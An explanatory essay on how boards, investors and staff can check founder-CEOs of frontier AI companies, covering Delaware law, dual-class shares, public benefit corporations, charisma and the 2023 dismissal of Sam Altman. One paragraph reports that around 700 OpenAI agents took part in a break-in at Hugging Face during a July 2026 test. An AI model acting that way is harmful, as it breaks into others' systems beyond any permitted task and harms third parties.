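# Founder-CEO power in frontier AI companies and how boards, investors and employees can check it

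## Who holds which powers in an AI company

Corporate control is the power to decide what a company does when its leaders disagree. For example, the chief executive of an AI company may want to release a new model that the directors think is too dangerous. Which side prevails depends on who appoints the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, who holds the shareholders' votes, and whether these people will use their powers.

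A frontier AI company trains models at the limit of what anyone can build, so nobody fully knows beforehand what they can do or what dangers they pose. The best-known American examples are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's firm xAI. All of these except Google are run by a chief executive who helped found the company, usually called a founder-CEO. Overseeing a founder-CEO means having the power to get information about the CEO's decisions, to block them and, if necessary, to dismiss the CEO.

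OpenAI has written rules for who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Guidelines it published in December 2023 let executives decide on a release and let the board reverse their decision, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse CEO decisions*. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates still makes the first decision, on the advice of an internal group, and a committee of directors can order a halt. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had met no pushback. *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's structure, recounts the testimony as an encouraging sign. The testimony is encouraging, but it is little evidence of what would happen if someone resisted a request.

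Anthropic's position is less clear. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told the journalist Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) that he had seen no explicit rule assigning such decisions to the board. Where a company has no special rule, ordinary corporate law applies, and under it the board outranks the chief executive.

### The board of directors

A board of directors is the small group with legal authority over a company's business. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's rules apply to their boards (SpaceX has moved to Texas). Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board either manages the company or directs those who do. Directors meet from time to time, many have other jobs, and they mostly leave daily management to officers, the most senior of whom is the chief executive.

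Unless the company's charter or bylaws set a different threshold, a board meeting is valid if more than half of all directors attend, and a decision passes if more than half of those present vote for it. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a valid meeting, and three of them can bind the company. Directors can also act without meeting, but only if all of them consent in writing. A chief executive who sits on the board can therefore block their own dismissal by refusing to sign the written consent, but at a meeting they have only one vote.

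Legally, dismissing a chief executive takes little more than a board vote. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, an official guide for non-specialists, lists hiring and firing executives among the board's ordinary business decisions. Shareholders do not have to approve, and no judge has to find the chief executive at fault. Unless the bylaws provide otherwise, the directors also choose the replacement. Making the dismissal last is harder, as OpenAI's directors found in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman and had him back within five days.

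Shareholders usually elect the directors and can remove them by majority vote, with or without a reason. A company can slow this down by dividing its board into three groups and electing one group a year. Shareholders can then normally remove a director only for cause, and a new majority of shareholders needs two annual elections to replace most of the board. A charter can also reserve certain seats for the holders of one class of share, and then only those holders can remove the directors in those seats without cause. The directors choose the chief executive and can dismiss them, but a chief executive who holds most of the shareholders' votes can replace the directors.

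Directors have two main legal duties when they use these powers. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its shareholders, not for themselves, so taking unreasonable steps to keep their own seats would breach it. It also requires them to make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for obeying the law and that senior managers follow them. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding and to read critically what managers give them.

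Courts apply these duties leniently. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly. The rule generally protects directors who dismiss a chief executive after honest and careful thought, as well as those who, after similar thought, keep one they should have dismissed. The law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. This is reasonable because part-time directors cannot check everything, but it means that a board gets much of its information from the people it is supposed to supervise.

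### Owning shares, holding votes and running the company

A share is a claim on part of a company's value and usually comes with a vote, but it carries no right to manage. The law text Open Casebook states that shareholders do not run the business. Somebody with 30% of the shares can cast 30% of the votes in an election of directors but cannot tell an engineer to postpone a launch.

Votes need not follow ownership either. Under a dual-class share structure, some shares carry more votes than others, usually so that founders keep control after selling most of the company to investors. If a founder holds 10 of a company's 100 shares and every share carries one vote, the founder casts 10 of the 100 votes. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each, the founder casts 100 votes and everyone else casts 90. A founder whose shares carry *k* votes each, when all other shares carry one, needs just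 over 1/(*k* + 1) of the shares to hold a majority of the votes. That is about 9.1% of the shares at ten votes each, and under 5% at twenty.

Gill Whitehead writes in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that SpaceX gives Musk and other insiders shares with ten times the votes of ordinary shares. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, did much to popularise this model. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic achieves a similar result with a single founders' share that carries 50.1% of the general vote.

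A nonprofit parent is another way to separate votes from ownership. It is an organisation with a charitable purpose and no shareholders, and it controls a business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, in October 2025 the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI's commercial company, Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees owned the remaining 47%. The Foundation nevertheless appoints every director of the commercial company and can replace any of them at any time.

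It is unclear how much independence this gives, because most of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the commercial board. Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, serve only on that board and attend the commercial board as non-voting observers.

### The public benefit corporation

The law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider outsiders' interests only so far as doing so benefits shareholders financially. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Both OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic take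 this form. If three more months of testing would cost $200 million in lost sales, conventional directors would have to justify the delay as eventually good for shareholders, perhaps because it averts lawsuits, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could count the safety of outsiders for its own sake.

Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh the public benefit alongside shareholders' profits, but it is hard to make them do so. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, they meet their duty to balance these interests if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, not the public the form is meant to benefit. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million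 if that is less. For a private company worth $100 billion, the threshold is about $2 billion, which would fall to $2 million if the company listed. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told Time in 2024 that the form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

OpenAI accepted stricter terms as a condition of its 2025 restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the directors of its commercial arm to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. It also lets the safety committee halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

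### Investors' vetoes and employees' shares

Investors in a young company rarely rely on votes alone. Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in start-ups, commonly get board seats and preferred shares, and often the power to veto certain major acts (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). Under such a veto, called a consent right, the company may not take a listed action until the holder agrees. An investor with 15% of the shares and a consent right over any sale of the company can stop a sale that the holders of the other 85% want.

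A holder of veto rights over a list of decisions cannot force a sale and has no say over anything not on the list. The OpenAI Foundation's list is typical. The commercial company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors. Model launches are not on the list, so the safety committee has a separate contractual right to approve them.

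Employee equity is pay in shares or rights to shares. An engineer with an option to buy 10,000 shares at $10 each gains $900,000 if the price reaches $100, and nothing if it stays below $10. But while the company is private, the gain exists only on paper because the shares can't be sold on a stock exchange.

A tender offer here means an organised sale in which employees of a private company sell some of their shares to investors at a set price. Anthropic ran a similar sale in 2025 but bought the shares itself. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that people with at least two years at the company could sell up to 20% of their holdings, to a maximum of $2 million each. Somebody with $5 million in shares could therefore sell $1 million, while the cap would limit somebody with $20 million to $2 million. Because their shares give them a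 large financial stake but few votes, staff have a strong interest in who leads the company but little formal say in it.

### Why the product changes the stakes

If the chief executive of a biscuit company makes a bad bet, the main losers are shareholders, who took the risk knowingly and can sell their shares. A bad release by an AI company may hurt people who own no shares, have no vote and never agreed to the risk. OpenAI's 2023 guidelines defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. Shareholders cannot be counted on to guard against losses that mostly fall on others, so somebody else needs the power to block the chief executive's decisions.

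In July 2026, during a test, around 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the coalition Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's own responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 and advised that stopping it was not required. The coalition could not establish whether the safety committee had heard of the earlier warning signs. This account doesn't show Altman overruling anyone, so it supports oversight of the company more directly than oversight of Altman himself. The reason to oversee him in particular is that he makes the first decision on a release. If he is mistaken, or too eager to beat a rival, only people with the information and the right to stop him can correct that decision.

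The opposite worry, that investors could remove a careful founder, deserves as much attention. Suppose a founder owns 10% of the company in ordinary one-vote shares and keeps delaying launches. Investors with 60% lose patience and elect new directors, who dismiss her, and the company releases the model. Israel told Time that a company gains commercially from being early to market with the best model, but that testing for longer gives it more confidence in the model's safety. In the same article, Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, asked what a careful company's board would do if the money ran out and a big technology firm offered more.

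Anthropic's arrangements are in part an attempt to prevent this. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that the structure may produce decisions against their financial interests, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. But the report also points to Meta, where investors asked for more caution. Meta pushed back for years against shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns.

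Giving a veto to people who care about the mission can also go wrong. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, a summary of their own research published by EIN Presswire, legal scholars recall that when Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it accepted independent directors with power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that they would end sales through the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever responded in 2022 by giving the licensee what it needed to keep selling there permanently, against the directors' wishes. The scholars conclude that people charged with protecting a mission may do too much as well as too little. Share structures have a similar weakness, since shares with ten votes each protect a founder's control whether the founder is careful or reckless.

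## What personal control is, and how it differs from voting control

Sam Altman held no significant equity in OpenAI in November 2023, so he could not have outvoted the directors who dismissed him. But most of OpenAI's staff and its lead investor, Microsoft, had signalled that they would rather work with Altman than with OpenAI without him, as Sundberg (2024) pointed out in *Altman, Musk, and the dangers of superstar CEOs*.

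Altman's return is an example of personal control, which is effective control over a company's decisions that rests on a person's reputation, relationships or knowledge and would not pass to a successor with the job. Personal control is easy to confuse with voting control because many founders have both. Investors can limit a founder's voting control by negotiating how many votes her shares carry, but they can't negotiate away the personal control she gets from her engineers' admiration.

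### Votes, position and following

A founder with enough votes can resign as chief executive and still choose the directors. A Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times in 2024 warned that founders who step back may therefore have given up little power.

Other powers come with the job. A chief executive hires, promotes and dismisses senior staff, and one who also chairs the board can usually call its meetings and set its agenda. A successor in both posts gets these powers immediately. Influence over who sits on the board passes only partly to a successor. A new chief executive may have a say in who joins next, but existing directors may still feel grateful to the person who invited them.

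That gratitude is part of a leader's following, along with trust and the belief that nobody else could do the job. A leader can keep that following after leaving the job. Howard Schultz didn't start Starbucks, but he led its expansion, and he twice returned to run the company after stepping down.

### How information becomes authority

Even a chief executive without a following decides many things that the board has the right to decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains this by separating formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In the paper's model, a principal with formal authority supervises an agent who proposes projects. A board and its management are one of the paper's examples.

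The board and the chief executive each put effort into learning which project is best. The board succeeds with probability *E* and the chief executive with probability *e*. If the board learns the answer, it picks its favourite, whatever the chief executive recommends. If only the chief executive knows, the board does best to accept the recommendation, because a blind choice could turn out very badly. If neither knows, they do nothing. The chief executive therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

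Suppose the board understands 20% of decisions and the chief executive understands 90%. Out of 100 decisions, the board will make 20 and the chief executive will make 72. The other 8 projects won't go ahead because neither understands them. The board could overrule the chief executive on any of those 72 decisions, but it doesn't understand them well enough to have a reason to.

The more a board trusts its chief executive, the less reason it has to inform itself. Let *B* be the profit from the board's favourite project, α the fraction of *B* that the board can expect from the chief executive's favourite, and *e* the probability that the chief executive is informed. The benefit to the board of becoming informed is (1 − α*e*)*B*. With *e* at 0.9, this is 0.55*B* if α is 0.5 and 0.19*B* if α is 0.9. It makes sense for a board to check less when it and the chief executive want nearly the same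 things. But Aghion and Tirole assume that the board knows α. Directors who admire a founder may overestimate it and so check too little.

The chief executive may also have a reason to keep the board uninformed. Let *e* be the fraction of decisions the chief executive understands, and β the fraction of their own best outcome they can expect from the board's favourite project. In the model, a subordinate gains from helping the board to learn only if β is greater than *e*. For example, a chief executive who understands 90% of decisions, and expects 60% of their best outcome when the board chooses its favourite project, does better by saying nothing. A very well-informed chief executive will therefore volunteer information only if their goals are almost the same as the board's.

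Overload and urgency further weaken the board's control. Aghion and Tirole observe that directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to rubber-stamp it. An AI company's directors would be in much the same position if they first heard about a model a few days before its launch. Close supervision has a drawback too, because a chief executive who expects the board to overrule them has less reason to look for good projects.

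Real authority of this kind becomes personal when only the founder has important knowledge, or when suppliers and researchers will deal only with the founder. But if a company records its safety tests and its staff can explain them, the board and a new chief executive can learn what the previous one knew.

### Charismatic authority

Aghion and Tirole started from the German sociologist Max Weber's writing on officials and workers who control an organisation they do not own. Weber's account of charisma fits a founder's following better. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he asked why people accept orders as legitimate. Under legal authority, they obey whoever holds an office under agreed rules, and under traditional authority, they obey whoever custom puts in charge. Under charismatic authority, they obey a particular person because they consider that person extraordinary.

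Weber used the word "charisma" for prophets and war heroes without judging whether their gifts were real, since followers will obey a leader as long as they believe in those gifts. But the leader has to keep proving the belief true. A prophet must work miracles and a warlord must win battles, and if they go too long without success, or their followers stop benefiting, their authority tends to disappear. An ordinary office-holder can have a bad year and still expect obedience, because the rules give them the right to it.

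Charismatic authority is also hard to transfer. Weber described several ways of passing it on: the leader names a successor, the closest followers pick one, the leader's family inherits it, or a ceremony attaches it to the office. All of these gradually replace devotion to a person with custom or rules, a process Weber called routinisation. A board that dismisses a charismatic founder can give a successor the title and salary, but it can't make the staff feel the same way about them.

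Weber described pure types, and no company fits one exactly. Employees of an AI company have salaries, shares and colleagues they like, so they may side with a founder for reasons other than the founder's charisma.

### The superstar CEO in court

*Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (Hamdani and Kastiel, 2023) brought a similar idea into corporate law. It describes chief executives whom directors, investors and markets believe to make a unique contribution to the company's value. As with Weber's prophets, this belief can give the leader power even if it is wrong. Even independent, conscientious directors will hesitate to question a strategy if everybody thinks the company succeeds because of the person who devised it. Replacing the chief executive's friends on the board with independent directors may therefore not help much.

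Hamdani and Kastiel think this power has limits. It will probably vanish when investors lose faith in the leader, and investors will not tolerate harm that exceeds what they believe the leader is worth. If they think a founder adds $10 billion compared with the best available replacement, they may tolerate misconduct that costs them $3 billion but not $15 billion. The limit protects only shareholders. Hamdani and Kastiel note that shareholders may also tolerate misconduct that hurts outsiders, as long as it does not greatly reduce the company's value.

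A court applied the idea in *Tornetta v. Musk*. In 2018 Tesla's board gave Elon Musk a pay package worth up to about $56 billion, and shareholder Richard Tornetta sued. The business judgment rule normally protects a board's pay decisions, but when a controlling shareholder is on the other side of a deal, a Delaware judge may require the defendants to prove that the process and the price were fair. The case therefore depended largely on whether Musk, who owned 21.9% of Tesla, controlled it.

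In January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that Elon Musk controlled Tesla, at least for the purposes of his pay deal. She left open whether he controlled the company in general. She called his shareholding significant but not decisive. If 80 of every 100 shares are voted, winning takes just over 40. Musk held almost 22, so he would have needed about 18 of the other 58, or roughly one in three.

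McCormick gave more weight to how Musk ran the company and how the directors behaved towards him. Musk was chief executive, chair and founder. He approved all financial plans, decided who got senior jobs, and stopped Tesla from accepting Bitcoin after the board approved it. One director, Antonio Gracias, testified that Musk "could have sold the entire company if he wanted to". Gracias had holidayed with Musk's family and held interests worth over $1 billion in companies that Musk controlled. Musk, his brother, Gracias and another friend made up half of the eight directors who remained when the board approved the package.

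The other directors did not bargain either. Musk proposed the size of the package, and the board did not seriously consider another figure until he changed it himself about six months later. He set the timetable or made last-minute proposals before six of the ten meetings where directors discussed the package. McCormick used Hamdani and Kastiel's concept to explain this deference, but she warned against using it widely because there is no exact line between a valuable chief executive and a superstar. She also noted that her court had refused in earlier cases to find control based on a high-status job alone.

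An earlier case about Musk ended differently. Shareholders sued over Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a solar energy company in which Musk was the largest shareholder. Another judge of the same court found that the board had neutralised any control Musk had tried to exert. An independent director, Robyn Denholm, had led the talks, and the board had rejected several of Musk's demands. Musk held a similar stake and the same posts in both cases, so a founder's following doesn't by itself give him control of a decision if directors are willing to refuse him.

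Tesla's shareholders approved the pay package again after McCormick cancelled it, although she found that the company had given them misleading information before the second vote. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the package on December 19, 2025. Quinn Emanuel's *Delaware High Court Hands Tesla and Musk Win in Pay Package Fight* (2026) reports that the justices thought the cancellation had wrongly left Musk unpaid for six years of work, and that they awarded Tornetta $1 in damages. Fenwick's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission* lists whether Musk controlled Tesla among the questions they left unanswered, and O’Connell (2025), in *Current Month (December 2025)*, quotes their admission that they had "varying views on the liability determination". McCormick's finding on control therefore stands without the higher court's endorsement.

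Delaware's legislature had meanwhile changed the rules. Under the definition it adopted in 2025, which Faegre Drinker's *The Corporate Guide* summarises, a person counts as a controlling stockholder in any of three cases:

- The person owns or controls a majority of the votes.
- The person has the right to get directors elected who hold a majority of the board's votes.
- The person has equivalent power because they hold at least a third of the votes and can also exercise managerial authority over the company.

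Musk's 21.9% would have fallen short of the new test's threshold. Some law professors argue that the older, looser test still applies alongside the new one. *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) calls that claim "jaw-dropping".

Lawyers also disagree about how new the looser test was. In *The Lost History of Transaction-Specific Control*, Pollman and Will (2025) argue that Delaware's judges once looked for a majority of the votes, or close to it, and only later found control at smaller and smaller stakes. But CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) cites two rulings from the 1930s in which the US Supreme Court refused to rule out control by someone with less than a third of the votes. Besides votes, the justices considered management roles, historical ties, financial dependence and contracts.

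The disagreement hardly matters for someone in Altman's position. In 2023 he had neither a large block of shares nor the right to choose most of the directors, so he would have met none of the three conditions, however loyal his staff were. Shareholders who complain about a founder's influence also need evidence about particular directors. In November 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a suit over The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company. According to Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Court’s Dismissal in Trade Desk Derivative Suit*, the shareholders alleged that a founder had outsized influence over the board but gave no specific facts showing that directors could not judge for themselves.

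### Charisma and company performance

Directors may defer to a charismatic founder because they expect the company to do worse under anyone else. Research gives them little reason to expect this based on charisma alone.

For *Does CEO Charisma Matter?* (2006), Bradley Agle, Nandu Nagarajan and colleagues asked 770 top managers at American companies to rate the charisma of their chief executives, 128 in all. Managers gave higher ratings after their company had done well, but higher ratings did not predict better performance afterwards, even in uncertain business conditions. Managers seem to have attributed charisma to chief executives who had already succeeded.

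An earlier study of 48 Fortune 500 companies, *Does Leadership Matter?* (David Waldman and colleagues, 2001), found that charisma predicted profitability only when managers considered the business environment uncertain. The AI business is uncertain, so this is the best evidence for deferring to a charismatic founder of an AI company. But 48 companies is a small sample, and Agle and colleagues did not find the same pattern in a larger one.

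A chief executive's fame seems to do their company some harm. *Superstar CEOs* (2009), by the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate, looked at American chief executives who won awards from business publications between 1975 and 2002. Magazines tend to pick winners at their peak, when some decline is likely anyway, so the paper compared the winners with similar chief executives who had not won. In the three years after an award, the winners' companies underperformed by 15% to 26%, while the winners' own pay rose. The effects were strongest in companies with weak governance. An award measures fame, which isn't quite the same as charisma, but fame is a large part of what makes a founder look irreplaceable.

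### A test for personal control

A board may defer to a founder simply because of their good track record. Directors can check a record, and they would give the same weight to a similar one from somebody they disliked. In practice, it is hard to tell this deference from devotion to the founder, because people see charisma in those who succeed. The difference is clearest when results turn bad, because support based on the record should weaken straight away, while devoted followers will make excuses for a time.

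Personal control also differs from entrenchment and from ordinary discretion. Entrenchment is protection against dismissal that works even if everyone else wants the leader gone, such as holding a majority of the votes. A chief executive who chooses between two chip suppliers without asking the board is only using the discretion that boards give to anyone in the job.

Two thought experiments help to separate personal control from the power that comes with an office or shares. First, imagine that a founder-CEO keeps their office and shares but loses their loyal following. Then imagine that a successor takes over the office. Personal control is any power that the founder loses in the first case and the successor doesn't gain in the second.

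Almost everything that protected Altman in 2023 was personal. He had only one vote on the board and no block of shares, so the directors could have dismissed him for good if he had not had a following. The people who briefly replaced him got the title, but most of the staff still wanted Altman. Some of them were probably worried that a collapse would make their shares worth far less, but their belief that the company's value depended on Altman in particular was also part of his following.

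Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta is nearly the reverse. He controls a majority of the votes, so he could keep his job even if every employee and every other shareholder turned against him. If he handed the job to someone else, he could still replace the board, which could then replace his successor. He may also have a devoted following, but it is hard to know how much power it gives him because he never needs to rely on it.

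Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, is an example of a leader whose influence comes from both his position and his following. In 2026 he took charge of both products and computing infrastructure, which together have nearly 1,500 staff, according to *V OpenAI roste moc jednoho muže, ale Altman to není*, an article on the Czech business site CzechCrunch. He gained responsibilities after other leaders left, including the head of research and the long-serving chief operating officer. People increasingly say that he has more influence than Altman in some key areas.

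Most of this power would pass to whoever got the job next. Altman or the board could give the products to one manager and the infrastructure to another, and the staff would then report to those managers. Forbes puts Brockman's fortune at $25.5 billion, about eight times Altman's, but his wealth doesn't give him a vote on OpenAI's directors, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints them.

Brockman has some personal standing. He helped start OpenAI, which operated largely from his flat in its early days, and he resigned in protest within hours of Altman's dismissal in 2023. That loyalty may have earned him trust that a newly hired executive would lack. But there is little evidence that OpenAI's staff would leave for his sake, as many threatened to do for Altman's, so it is safer to treat his influence in 2026 as coming mainly from his position.

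## The argument that a well-supported leader can resist the board

In November 2023, before anyone knew whether Altman would return, Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* judged that OpenAI's board "was never going to win a fight with him", even if it had explained itself well. The newsletter's main reason was Altman's popularity. A fuller version of the argument applies to any AI company whose staff and investors support its leader:

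1. Dismissing a leader is useful only if the company still functions afterwards.
2. Most of an AI company's value depends on staff who can leave, and on money and computing power that others supply.
3. If the board dismisses a well-supported leader, staff and investors will side with the leader.
4. Their threat to leave is credible because rivals will take them.
5. The board foresees all this, or learns it when it tries.

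On this argument, the board's legal right to dismiss the leader gives it little real authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board lacks real authority because it doesn't know which project to choose, whereas here the directors may know what they want and still be unable to get it.

### Whether the company survives

A board that replaces a chief executive to improve the company leaves the successor with little to run if most of the engineers quit. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023 and briefly its interim chief executive, testified that the company "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that it would probably have broken up if she hadn't acted quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Murati was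 defending her own part in Altman's return, and nobody can check what would have happened without it.

Some directors might accept a company's collapse. OpenAI's board owed its duty to a nonprofit's mission. On November 19, 2023, Murati texted Altman about the directors: "They don't care if everyone quits". She added that they only wanted to keep his hand off AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people. Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad* reproduces these texts from the court record. They give Murati's impression on a tense evening, not the directors' own words. But the view she described is coherent, because directors who think a company is dangerous under its leader may prefer losing all its staff to keeping that leader.

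That preference makes sense only if the staff then do something less dangerous. If they all follow the leader to a new employer, they can build the same models there, and the directors will have lost their only power over the work. Altman texted Murati that night that if he could not return, "we have a new thing and the compute and the ip" (computing power and intellectual property). A board would achieve more if the staff scattered among several rivals, because the leader would no longer lead most of them.

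The argument also depends on many employees leaving, or a smaller number whom the company can't replace. A company of 1,000 can replace 50 people fairly easily, but it may never recover from losing 900.

### Staff, money and computing power

An AI company whose staff walked out would still own its trained models and brand, just as a copper company would still own its mine, but it would need researchers to design the next model and a huge amount of computing power to train it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that AI start-ups are unusually dependent on scarce talent and on big technology companies. It cites Altman's remark to an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

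OpenAI also needed money. Platformer wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT was not close to making a profit, that the company needed new capital to keep operating, and that it was hard to see how it could raise enough after the dismissal. OpenAI has since raised larger sums, including $122 billion in one funding round in 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI expands COO Brad Lightcap’s role as AGI chief steps away*.

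However, a company keeps its trained models when employees resign. If it has hundreds of millions of users, it can keep selling its existing products while it hires new researchers. Contracts may prevent its suppliers from cutting off its computing power, and a supplier that owns part of the company would damage its own investment by doing so. Microsoft's shares fell when news of Altman's dismissal broke, so Microsoft had its own reason to fear OpenAI's collapse.

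These assets give a board time, but customers will gradually leave if rivals release better models and the company doesn't. How long the board can hold out depends largely on the company's finances. If the company is profitable, the board can pay people to stay and wait for tempers to cool, but if the company has to raise billions within a few months, investors can demand the leader's return as a condition of investing. The board would be in a stronger position if the company no longer needed outside money, or if AI systems could do much of the researchers' work.

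### Why staff and investors might side with the leader

The Harvard chapter takes the phrase "amoral drift" from two professors, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the tendency of public companies to abandon their social commitments. Suppose a company avoids polluting and its shares trade at $100. A bidder offers $110 a share because it plans to save money by polluting. A small shareholder may dislike the plan, but her few shares will hardly affect whether the bid succeeds, so she sells. The directors foresee the takeover, so they start polluting first to raise the share price and keep their jobs.

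OpenAI and Anthropic tried to protect their boards from this pressure by limiting shareholders' power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they guarded against the wrong people. Start-ups rarely have enough cash to pay scarce researchers and computing suppliers what they can demand, so they pay partly in shares. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, then want profits as much as any shareholder does, and they can also halt the company by withdrawing their work or their computers.

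Shares also make staff more willing to take risks. An engineer who earns only a salary may lose her job if a risky product fails, and she gains little if it succeeds. If she also owns shares, its success could make her rich. A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. When the board dismissed Altman, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering whether to value the company's equity at zero, which alone could have made staff want him back.

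The chapter says it "can only speculate" about what happened in 2023. Its theory also predicts that staff and investors will support whoever promises the most profit, whether or not that person is the founder. Many of OpenAI's staff and investors thought that person was Altman. But if a cautious founder kept delaying a lucrative model and the board replaced her with someone who would release it, the theory suggests that staff and investors would welcome her dismissal.

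Staff may back a leader for money, out of loyalty, or because they don't know why the board acted. Those who care mainly about money would accept any successor who could protect the value of their shares. Loyal staff would follow the leader to a worse-paid job, even after hearing a good case against the leader. Staff who lack information would change sides if the board showed them convincing evidence.

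Murati had little reason to be loyal to Altman. She testified that he told different people opposite things and undermined her in her job. Yet she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his dismissal. Fear that the company would collapse and a lack of information explain her behaviour better than loyalty does. But she was only one executive, and hundreds of her colleagues may have had other motives.

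A board can address employees' lack of information by explaining its reasons, but their financial incentives are harder to change. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers giving staff more shares if the company meets its safety goals over about three years, and fewer if it doesn't. But somebody would have to measure safety, and some dangers may take much longer than three years to appear. The chapter also suggests borrowing from lenders who care about the mission, on terms that penalise the company for abandoning it, so that the company could pay staff in cash instead of shares. Few lenders may be willing to lend enough on those terms.

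The premise that staff and investors will side with the leader is the easiest of the five to doubt. OpenAI's largest investors said in 2026 that they supported Altman, but Mint's *Sam Altman's side hustles blur the line* reported that some shareholders had privately suggested the board's chair, Bret Taylor, as a successor. OpenAI's staff don't always defer to its leaders either. Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that they made Brockman back down. In many start-ups the investors control the board, and Fan and Nguyen point out that this gives them influence over hiring and firing senior managers. Such investors can dismiss a founder themselves, and some have done so.

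Defenders of the argument can reply that it applies only to leaders who still have support when the board acts. This reply preserves the premise but narrows the argument, because directors then have to judge how firm a particular leader's support is. Private doubts about the leader won't help directors much if the doubters stay quiet until they see what others do.

### How a protest letter gathers signatures

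Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows how people's decisions can depend on one another in this way. A person's threshold is the number, or proportion, of others who must act before the benefits of joining in outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Someone with an insecure job, for example, will usually wait for more colleagues to go on strike than someone with a secure one. At an AI company, an engineer whose visa depends on her job might want to see hundreds of names on a letter before signing, while a famous researcher with several job offers might sign first.

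The sociologist Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot even if nobody else does, one will riot if one other person does, one needs two others, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone who needs two others replaces the person who needed one, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. The two crowds differ by only one person, yet a newspaper would probably describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as peaceful citizens watching a troublemaker.

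The same thing can happen with a protest letter. The following numbers are invented. A board dismisses the chief executive of a company with 100 employees, and some of them write a letter threatening to resign. The employees fall into four groups:

| Employees in the group | Signatures they need to see before signing | Total after they sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 | 60 |
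| 40 | 60 | 100 |

Everyone signs. But if the group of 20 needed to see 15 signatures instead of 10, the letter would stop at 10.

In general, let *F*(*x*) be the number of employees willing to sign once *x* people have signed. If *x* people have signed, *F*(*x*) will have signed at the next step, and the number of signatures stops growing when *F*(*x*) = *x*. In the original example, *F*(0) = 10, *F*(10) = 30, *F*(30) = 60 and *F*(60) = 100. If the group of 20 needs 15 signatures before joining, *F*(10) = 10, so nobody else signs.

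Only 10 of the 100 employees in the original example would have signed without seeing other signatures. A nearly unanimous letter is therefore poor evidence that nearly everybody is devoted to the leader. Equally, a letter that stops at 10 signatures doesn't show that the other 90 employees agree with the board. Granovetter warned against inferring what individuals want from what a group does.

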